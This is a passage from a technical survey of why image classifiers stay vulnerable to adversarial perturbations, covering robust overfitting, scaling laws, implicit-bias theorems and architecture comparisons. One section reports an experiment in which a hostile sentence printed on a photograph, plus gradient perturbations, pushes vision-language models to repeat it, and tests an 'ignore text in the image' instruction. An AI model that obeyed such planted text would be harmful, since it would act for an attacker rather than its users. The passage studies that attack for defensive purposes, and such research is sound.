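Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that depth helps on ImageNet. They used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, but their attacker had to force the network into one randomly chosen class, which is much harder than causing any error. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with a gain of only 0.5 points in accuracy under ordinary training. Robust accuracy kept rising up to 638 layers, and the robust 638-layer network was also 6.1 points more accurate on clean images than the 152-layer one. Xie and Yuille took this as a sign of underfitting, meaning that even very deep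 networks are too small to fit attacked images well.

But in the same experiments, changing the normalisation affected robust accuracy much more than changing the depth. A 152-layer network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images reached only 20.9% robust accuracy with batch normalisation, which rescales each activation by its mean and variance over the current batch of images. These statistics differ considerably between clean and attacked images. When Xie and Yuille switched to group normalisation, which computes the statistics from each image separately, the same training mixture gave 39.0%. Both networks had 152 layers, so the 18-point gain did not come from size.

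The activation function also matters. According to *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), standard adversarial training gave a 50-layer ReLU network 33.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and tripling the depth raised this to 39.4%. Replacing the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with a smooth curve raised the 50-layer network's accuracy to 42.3%. Tripling the depth then added only 3.7 points. A ReLU network can closely imitate a smooth curve with some extra units, so the smooth function probably helps by making training easier. Added depth may have helped the ReLU networks partly by compensating for harder training.

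### Robust overfitting

If a network is too small to fit attacked images, it should do badly on the images it trained on. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the training procedure first reduced its step size. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept going down. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried:

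| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Robust test accuracy at its peak | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These figures come from PGD attacks, and AutoAttack would probably give lower ones. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on clean test images usually keeps improving or levels off even after a network fits its whole training set.

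The pattern counts against a simple shortage of capacity for two reasons. First, the WideResNet that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained resisted attacks on most of its training images, so it had enough parameters to be robust on tens of thousands of images. Second, a network that loses robustness late in training clearly had enough capacity for it, because the same network was more robust earlier in training.

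Rice and colleagues showed that stopping training at the peak improved robustness as much as several years of new training methods had. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES against the same attack. Penalties on large weights and various distortions of the training images did no better than stopping early, but more data did. When they added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the peak for a ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8% with no change in the network's size.

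A capacity limit is still possible, because a rule that works on new images may need more parameters than memorising the training set does. Rice and colleagues also found that wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy on test images, although networks of every width overfitted. Size therefore helps even when a smaller network can fit its training images. This may be because a wider network can express a better rule, or just because training is more likely to find a better rule in a wider network.

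The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the underfitting that Xie and Yuille described, since robust accuracy fell by more than half when training continued. But the two studies used different perturbation budgets, and a network may well underfit at 16/255 and overfit at 4/255. Xie and Yuille also inferred underfitting from the gains from added depth, not from errors on the training images.

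### Scaling laws for adversarial training

To study the effects of model size and training data separately, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks that, with rare exceptions, saw each image only once and so could not overfit by memorising it. They used image generators to produce up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images at each of seven quality levels, and trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million of them.

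They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

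The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Forty runs on the best images determined these five values, and runs on three other sets of images determined the two quality exponents. The formula also predicted the losses for two further generators not used in the fit, but it fitted poorly when the worst generator was included.

The size term A/N^α shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the data term shrinks as D grows. Halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. E′ stays the same however large the network or the dataset becomes.

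To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}\ \approx\ 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (some of them repeats), the two formulas together give an accuracy of about 74% under PGD. The measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The formulas also divide the network's errors among their presumed causes:

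| Term in the formula | Loss | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size, A/N^α | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Limited number of images, B′/D^β | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect synthetic images, E′ − E | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
| Remaining constant, E | 0.480 | 10.2 points |

An infinitely large WideResNet trained on the same images would therefore reach only about 78%. The size term subtracts about 12 points for the smallest network, which has 6 million parameters, and would subtract less than one point at a trillion parameters.

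A direct comparison suggests that size is not the main bottleneck for the best models. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The earlier network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

The formula probably understates the effect of size for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks had higher losses than the formula predicted. Including those runs hardly changed the fitted values, but they are the study's best evidence of a real capacity shortage. Nearly all the images were new to the network, so memorisation could not explain the extra loss,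 and larger networks did make use of the same data.

### The predicted plateau

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only E = 0.48 would remain, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also around this level, and that coming close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. The 10³⁰ operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024.

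According to their formula for training computation, about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, the best network trainable with 10³⁰ operations would have about 3 trillion parameters, train on 45 trillion images, and reach about 88.7% accuracy. A thousandth of that computation would give 87.4%, so the figure of 10³⁰ depends heavily on how close to the plateau a network has to come. It is more useful as a sign that scaling has become very inefficient than as an estimate of the computation needed.

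The plateau depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no constant term, so the lowest achievable loss keeps falling as computation grows. For images with an FID of 1.76, the power law gives a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% accuracy. The formula with a constant gives 0.61, or about 80%, and its loss for those images can never go below 0.56. The runs used to fit both formulas took fewer than 10²¹ operations each, too few to show which formula holds at 10²⁵. A third formula, which allows for more overfitting to poor images, has a constant of 0.52 and a plateau near 87%.

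Converting loss to accuracy is another extrapolation, because the straight line was fitted to networks with accuracy far below 90%. No image generator has an FID of 0 either, and with the best images available to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy would plateau at about 84%.

If the plateau is real, invalid images may not fully explain it. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute it to them because the people they tested also labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly, but the two similar percentages could have different causes. E includes any error that does not shrink with N or D. All eight networks were WideResNets with the same activation function, trained with ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss, so E would also include any errors that this shared design produces at every size.

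If a network only adds up separate scores for each patch, its loss on a task that requires comparing patches would level off above zero as the network grew. Someone who fitted a scaling law only to such networks might conclude that the task had an irreducible error, even though an architecture that compares distant parts would solve it.

WideResNets have no such obvious blind spot, and very wide ones can presumably approximate any continuous function of a small picture. If so, E cannot be a limit on what WideResNets can express however large they are, but it could still be a limit on what adversarial training finds in networks of this design. In that case, an architecture with a different inductive bias might have a lower E. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest repeating the study with vision transformers on ImageNet.

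### ImageNet and web-scale training

Experiments on ImageNet have covered more architectures, but none of them varied size, data and quality as systematically. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) compared two transformers with similar numbers of parameters. Transformers divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. ViT-B can combine information from all the patches, while Swin-B at first combines it only across neighbouring ones. With a standard recipe and a budget of 4/255, Swin-B had a robust accuracy of 37.91% under AutoAttack and ViT-B had 28.81%.

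An improved recipe raised these figures to 38.61% and 34.62%. The difference between the architectures shrank from 9.1 points to 4.0, so more than half of ViT-B's apparent architectural weakness came from its training. ViT-B's clean accuracy also rose, from 62.34% to 69.10%. It could not have gained on both measures at once if it had already been using all its capacity.

The 38.61% was a record in 2022, and the best models on the leaderboard now reach about 62% with the larger Swin-L. That gain does not isolate the effect of size, because the training also differed. For instance, the 2022 networks made only ten passes through the data to save time.

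The computation required is still the main obstacle to cleaner comparisons. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten PGD steps to three for its ImageNet runs. Its method for easing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. The gains are small, but a network of fixed size again improved on both measures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) found that for text classifiers, which face different attacks, the computation needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grows only as N^0.60.

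The largest training sets come from the web. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder turns a picture into features, which a language model uses to write the answer. The original version had no adversarial training and scored 0.0% under attack on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. FARE-LLaVA, whose encoder had some adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, scored 23.0%. Delta2-LLaVA, which was trained adversarially both on web-scale data and while learning to answer questions, scored 61.0%.

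Web-scale adversarial training is feasible and produces much more robust models. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the amount of data, because Delta2-LLaVA was also trained against larger perturbations than FARE-LLaVA (up to 8/255 rather than 2/255), and FARE-LLaVA's adversarial training covered only the image encoder.

### Scale without adversarial training

Some studies report that scale improves "adversarial robustness" but use the term for something else. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were random changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, altered objects, corruptions such as blur, and changes of style. None used the model's gradients or searched for the worst change within a size limit, and many were plainly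 visible.

The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after they were changed, fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models also tended to have more training data, and the figure for data does not correct for model size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, and it was trained on far fewer images than some models that did slightly worse.

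Zimmerli and colleagues also showed six people pictures covered by the patterns, and the participants' accuracy stayed above 93% even with the strongest patterns. Most of the five models did much worse. The exception was a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with similar patterns. It kept much of its accuracy without any increase in size, but its resistance did not extend to patterns in new colours.

These results concern a different gap between networks and people from the one measured on the leaderboards. A model can cope well with blur and masks and still fail completely when an attacker computes a perturbation specifically for it.

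### More computation at test time

An ordinary classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture. If this limits robustness, a model that can do more computation on difficult pictures should be more robust, even without more parameters. Reasoning models offer a way to test this, because they write intermediate steps before answering and can write more of them when allowed.

McDonald and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on perturbed images. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. The attackers had made the perturbations for Google's Bard, so an attack tailored to o1 would probably have succeeded more often.

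McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps only if the model is already fairly robust. In one experiment, they showed the three LLaVA models a photograph with a hostile sentence written on it and used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to make each model repeat the sentence. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model was further from repeating the sentence.

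| Model | Budget in adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 2/255 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 8/255 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. In other experiments, the less robust models also benefited from extra computation once McDonald and colleagues reduced the attacker's budget.

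They found the same pattern in InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. It gained little from longer reasoning on the perturbed images made for Bard, but considerably more from light adversarial fine-tuning of its image encoder. For one picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model wrote that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

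A likely explanation is that the language model can reason only about the features the encoder passes on, and an attack on an ordinary encoder corrupts those features before the reasoning starts. The amount of computation after the encoder was therefore not the main limit. The encoder's architecture was not the whole problem either, since fine-tuning made the same encoder more robust. The experiments do not show how much robustness such fine-tuning can add. Neither an attacker's loss nor a score on images made for another model measures robust accuracy as the leaderboard defines it.

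The perturbations also changed as the models became more robust. When McDonald and colleagues attacked the original LLaVA to make it call a football a cube, the successful perturbation looked like noise and the ball stayed round. The successful perturbation against Delta2-LLaVA gave the ball a visibly cube-like shape.

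## If a network can express robust features, why might training miss them?

Many parameter settings fit the same training images, and gradient descent reaches some of them far more easily than others. If the settings it reaches are fragile, the network can end up less robust than its capacity allows. This is hard to show with photographs because nobody can write down the robust classifier that training should have found. With artificial data, researchers can construct that classifier and compare it with the one training produces.

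### A robust network that training does not find

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that fall into k clusters. All points in a cluster have the same label, +1 or −1, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to one another. For example, each cluster might be one view of a cat or a dog, labelled only "cat" or "dog".

A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster can classify such data robustly. If each centre μⱼ has length 1 and label yⱼ, the network is

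$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(4\,\mu_j^{\top}x-2\big)$$

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron outputs 2. The other neurons receive about −2 and output 0. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the input halfway to a cluster with the other label, a distance of √2/2 (about 0.71). Frei and colleagues prove that, even for noisy inputs, this network is almost always right and resists perturbations of up to an eighth of a centre's length.

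They then analyse training by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow moves towards a non-robust network instead. This network classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of length about 1/√k changes nearly all of its answers.

These fragile networks behave much like a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from every cluster. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them positive, and an input lies at the centre of a positive one, so its score is 1. An attacker lowers the input's reading on each positive cluster by 0.01 and raises it on each negative cluster by 0.01. Together, the 100 changes lower the score by 1, to 0. Because the changes are at right angles to one another, their combined length is only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. In the robust network, the same perturbation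 lowers the output only from 2 to 1.96, because only one neuron is active.

The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task was fragile for the same reason, but no classifier could be both robust and highly accurate on that task. Here, a network of the same form can express a classifier that is both.

The result holds for any number of neurons, so a wider network would not help. More data would not help either, because the theorem holds whenever the training set includes every cluster. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust with the same data. Apart from its sign, the same attack works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow might reach. Similarly, one perturbation can often fool a real network on many images, and perturbations made for one network often fool another.

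An earlier version of the theorem, by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), covered only perturbations of the training examples and applied only when there were fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions.

### Why gradient flow prefers the fragile solution

The proof uses an existing theorem about the networks that gradient flow approaches. Their parameters θ, up to overall scale, satisfy the conditions for a stationary point of this problem:

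$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ \ge\ 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Training thus favours small parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because the loss has no explicit term for it. The optimisation problem also has no term for the distance between an input and the nearest point where the network's answer changes.

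In the example with 100 clusters, small parameters and robustness conflict. A network with one neuron per class, which adds up the evidence from that class's 50 clusters, can have a ½‖θ‖² as small as about 14. A network with a separate neuron and threshold for each cluster, like the robust one, needs at least about 224. This comparison shows why keeping parameters small favours sharing neurons, but it is not a proof, because a stationary point need not have the smallest value.

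In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that when gradient descent starts from small weights, the weights of each hidden neuron approach an average of the cluster centres in one class. The proof assumes at least on the order of k¹⁰ input dimensions, where k is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and a constant of 1, that would be 10 billion dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. However, they observed the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the proof may need this assumption more than the effect does.

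### Finer labels

If a network averages clusters because they share a label, giving each cluster its own label might prevent this. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that it does on their data. They train a network to identify the cluster, then add up its probabilities for the clusters in each class. Each neuron learns a single cluster's centre, and the robustness of the resulting two-class classifier is within a constant factor of the best possible.

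Finer labels don't ensure robustness unless the training algorithm's implicit bias also favors robust solutions. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that labels every cluster correctly but is still fragile, because each neuron responds both to its own cluster and to the sum of all clusters in the class. Gradient descent happens to avoid this solution.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks on real images. For CIFAR-10, they merged the first five classes into one group and the last five into another, and for MNIST they separated odd from even digits. On each dataset, they trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When they converted the second network's answers to the same two groups, it was more accurate under attack than the first on both datasets. The networks had the same architecture and training images, so the difference came from the labels.

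On CIFAR-10, though, the "finer" labels in this experiment are the dataset's ordinary labels, and a network given standard training on them has 0.0% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Merging classes therefore cannot be the main cause of fragility on CIFAR-10. Networks may still average over different kinds of picture within a class, such as different breeds and poses, but the experiment had no labels for these.

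### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two class labels and changed the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU raises each neuron's output to a power p and rescales it by the length of the neuron's weights:

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{\top}x)\big]^p}{\|w_j\|^{\,p-1}}$$

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network. For an input of length 1, a higher p multiplies each neuron's ordinary output by cos(θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that averages 50 clusters has a cosine of 0.14 with each centre, so p = 3 makes its response to each centre 50 times weaker, but it doesn't weaken a neuron's response to a centre it points straight at.

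This changes what happens early in training, while the weights are still small and mostly change direction. In an ordinary ReLU network, all the clusters that activate a neuron pull on it equally, and it turns towards their average. With p = 3, nearby clusters pull harder, so the neuron tends to turn towards the centre of a single cluster.

The power also weakens an attack that spreads small changes over many clusters. With p = 3 and one neuron per cluster, the attack on the 100-cluster example lowers the correct neuron's output from 1 to 0.97. The 50 opposing neurons together contribute 50 × 0.01³, or 0.00005.

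Min and Vidal calculated that the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√k, and the classifier with separate centres at about √2/2 (0.71). They conjectured that gradient flow reaches the averaging classifier when the network uses an ordinary ReLU, and the classifier with separate centres when it uses a suitable p of at least 3. Li, Pan and colleagues proved a version of the claim about the ordinary ReLU. Min and Vidal proved the other claim for every p above 2, with a squared-error loss, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). They also proved that no classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2 on this data without losing considerable accuracy, so the trained network is nearly optimal.

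The 2025 proof requires tight clusters, cluster centres at exact right angles to each other, and small initial weights that place each relevant neuron clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random initial weights in many dimensions do not meet this last condition. In simulations, networks with small random initial weights still reached the robust classifier, but networks with large initial weights were less robust.

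The 2025 paper also compares several architectures on the same data, which has 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons did not become robust, and neither did a four-layer version, a network using tanh (another common activation function), or a linear classifier. The polynomial network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness, even though its training included no attacked examples.

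The remedy's effect is less clear on real images. In the 2024 experiments, networks that had to separate odd from even MNIST digits became more robust as p increased, and their clean accuracy rose slightly. But their neurons did not learn the individual digits, though the theory suggests they would. Min and Vidal found that the hidden activations were more varied, and suspect that this explains the gain. They found similar improvements when they trained small classifiers on features that a fixed ResNet-152 extracted from Caltech256, a collection of photographs. Neither experiment tested whether the activation function makes a deep network robust when the network is trained directly on photographs.

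On the clustered data, changing the architecture solved the problem even though the ordinary ReLU network could already express a robust classifier. Therefore, a new architecture's better performance doesn't by itself show that the old one lacked capacity.

### From clusters to adversarial training on photographs

The theorems of Frei, Min and their colleagues concern ordinary training, while the best models on the leaderboard use adversarial training. An adversarial loss would penalise averaging, because with 100 clusters and a budget of 0.3, the averaging classifier would be wrong on almost every attacked example. The theorems do not establish whether gradient descent on that loss would find the network with separate neurons.

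More is known about linear classifiers. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget moves the weights towards the robust max-margin direction, which leaves the largest margin after the worst allowed perturbation. An earlier proof required steps no larger than about e^(−√d), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that limit is roughly 10⁻²⁴, far too small for real training. The new analysis allows larger steps and gives a faster rate of convergence.

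On the data with 100 clusters, divided equally between the classes, no linear classifier, whatever its direction, can withstand a perturbation longer than 0.1 around every centre. This is a limit on capacity, so adversarial training cannot remove it. A ReLU network does not have this limit, but ordinary training leads it to a solution that is about as fragile.

It is also uncertain how well clusters describe photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) applied a standard statistical test to a pretrained encoder's features and reports that they conform to a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The test checks the shape of the clusters, not whether their centres are at right angles. Even if the features are well separated, a fragile encoder can turn an attacker's small change in pixels into a large change in features.

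### Too few examples

In the cluster theorems, the training set contains enough information to build a robust classifier. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a simple problem where it may not, although an accurate classifier is easy to learn. There are two classes, and each input is the class centre plus random noise:

$$x\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\ \le\ c\,d^{1/4}$$

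The centre θ* is unknown, and c is a constant. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

For instance, suppose d is 10,000, each coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The weights from a single example are then mostly noise. But that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. The new input's score averages about 10,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

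An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, so the score falls by roughly 10,200. This is more than the average score, so the attack succeeds on more than half of all inputs. If the weights were θ*, their absolute values would add up to only 10,000 and the attack would lower the score by 2,500. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to make the classifier robust here, because the attack then lowers the score by about 3,800.

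In general, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for robust classification, unless ε is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that, at the highest noise level, any learner with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples does little better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, inputs with 100 times as many dimensions therefore require roughly ten times as many examples for robust classification, while one example is still enough for accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

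The lower bound applies to every architecture and training method, so neither a larger network nor more computation can overcome it. Enough additional data does solve the problem, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. In the cluster problem, by contrast, the data was already sufficient, but gradient flow did not exploit it.

For other data, the number of examples needed depends on the architecture. In a second problem, each coordinate of the input is exactly +1 or −1, and it matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs only one example for clean accuracy, but the number it needs for robustness can grow almost in proportion to √d. If the network first replaces every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1, one example is enough for robustness too, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change any sign and this step removes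 it.

MNIST digits are mostly black or white, much like the inputs in this problem. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a similar thresholding layer gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known at ε = 0.1, with no other change to the architecture or training. It also greatly reduced the number of training images needed. Photographs have many intermediate values, so the same layer would discard much of their detail.

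Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. It classified all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it generalised poorly mainly under attack. On MNIST, where robust accuracy reached about 90%, training and test errors stayed close together. When the researchers varied the number of SVHN training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

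This pattern suggests a shortage of data, which agrees with the gains that Rice and colleagues later obtained from extra images. But it could also reflect the network's inductive bias, since a learner with better assumptions about images might need fewer of them. The scaling fits attribute less than 6 points of the best current model's lost accuracy to a shortage of images, so the shortage does not seem to explain most of that model's errors.

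### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

A learner may have enough data to identify a robust classifier but be unable to find one in a reasonable time. Bubeck and colleagues (2019) and Degwekar and colleagues (2019) showed that limited computation could explain why learned models are vulnerable. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to the number of parameters.

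The basic task uses a long hidden string P of zeros and ones. Each input selects some positions in the string, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. If P is random, a model that stores much less than the whole string does no better than chance. A learning algorithm can quickly work out P from examples, so the task is not hard to learn, but it requires a large model.

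Now suppose a pseudorandom generator produces P from a short seed. Such a generator turns a few random digits into many that no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. A learner with unlimited time could try every seed and store only the right one, but an efficient learner cannot exploit the hidden pattern, so it still has to store all of P.

A robust model must store even more. Garg and colleagues add a second long string, Q, which disguises the input. A model that knows Q can remove the disguise and use an error-correcting code to undo the attacker's changes. To a model without Q, the attacked input looks random. If Q also comes from a short seed, a learner with unlimited time can again store just the seed, but an efficient learner must store all of Q.

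Garg and colleagues can make the differences in model size as large as any chosen polynomial. In one of their examples, a learner with unlimited time needs about λ parameters for a robust model, where λ sets the difficulty of the task. An efficient learner needs about λ⁵ for clean inputs and λ¹⁰ for attacked ones. If λ is 100 and we ignore constants, the unlimited learner needs 100 parameters, while the efficient learner needs 10 billion for clean inputs and 10²⁰ for attacked ones.

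In a scaling experiment, this would look just like a lack of representational capacity, because small networks would fail and larger ones would succeed even though a small network could express the robust classifier. Garg and colleagues suggest that limited computation might explain why small networks are less accurate than large ones when expressive power alone cannot.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Garg and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that real learning problems behave this way. Photographs probably do not contain cryptographic secrets, and a brain would face the same difficulty unless evolution had already supplied the seed. The theorem is better evidence that researchers can confuse size with learnability than that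 they do so on ImageNet.

Limiting the attacker's computation can also reduce the size a robust model needs. In one task, each input includes a digital signature that only an attacker with unlimited time could forge. A model with a small, fixed number of parameters is robust against every efficient attacker, but only a large model is robust against an unlimited one. The attacks in AutoAttack are efficient, so a lower bound that assumes an unlimited attacker may overstate the model size needed for the benchmark.

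### Texture and shape

One supposed limit of convolutional networks turned out to depend on their training images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

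Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class but the outlines of objects mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the label that matched the shape 81% of the time. The architecture could therefore express shape-based features, but relying on texture was an easier way to reduce the training loss on ordinary photographs.

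The shape-based network also coped better with many distortions, including noise and changes in contrast. None of these distortions was optimised to fool the network, so the results do not measure adversarial robustness. A feature can depend on shape and still be non-robust. If a network recognises an outline by adding up weak evidence from thousands of pixels, an attacker can change its answer by shifting each pixel slightly, just as with texture. The experiment is strong evidence that convolutional networks can learn to rely on shape, but it leaves open whether they can learn the robust features that people use.

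### Comparing architectures

The ImageNet experiments with smooth activation functions and transformers showed that architecture affects robust accuracy when the training method stays the same. But a better training recipe more than halved Swin-B's lead over ViT-B, so training two architectures the same way is not always a fair comparison, because a recipe can suit one better than the other.

Robustness also depends on how a fixed number of parameters is arranged. Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones. Depth may help a network express robust functions, or it may only help training find them.

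Some designs borrow directly from the brain. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, placed a fixed set of filters in front of a ResNet-50. They modelled the filters on cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and added random noise to their outputs. Without adversarial training, this raised average accuracy under a set of attacks by about 35 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. But the attacks were weak, with a maximum ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet.

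A generative classifier models what pictures of each class look like and chooses the class that best accounts for the input. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for such a classifier built from an image generator, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model in its comparison. The classifier runs the generator many times for each picture, so strong attacks require a lot of computation, which makes its score harder to trust than that of an ordinary network.

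Multi-scale ensembles show most clearly why caution is needed. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions, partly in imitation of the eye, and combined predictions from many of its layers. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, which would have rivalled the best models on the leaderboard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions hid useful gradients from the standard attacks. Attacks adapted to the design reduced the network's robust accuracy to below 15% on both datasets.

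## Do people rely on non-robust features too?

Experiments have only tested people with transferred attacks, which use images optimised to fool a network. Resisting a transferred attack is weak evidence that a system would resist a direct one. Nakkiran's perturbations almost never fooled a newly trained network, although that network was presumably as easy to attack directly as the original. So people may rely on non-robust features without anyone having noticed.

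There is also a mathematical reason for suspicion. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite a claim by Ford and colleagues (2019) about any classifier, human or machine, that sometimes errs on pictures with random noise. In high dimensions, such a classifier must also have adversarial examples. Suppose a viewer misreads a share μ (less than half) of the noisy versions of a photograph, where the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. At least half of the noisy versions then have a misread version within an ℓ2 distance of

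$$\sigma\cdot\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

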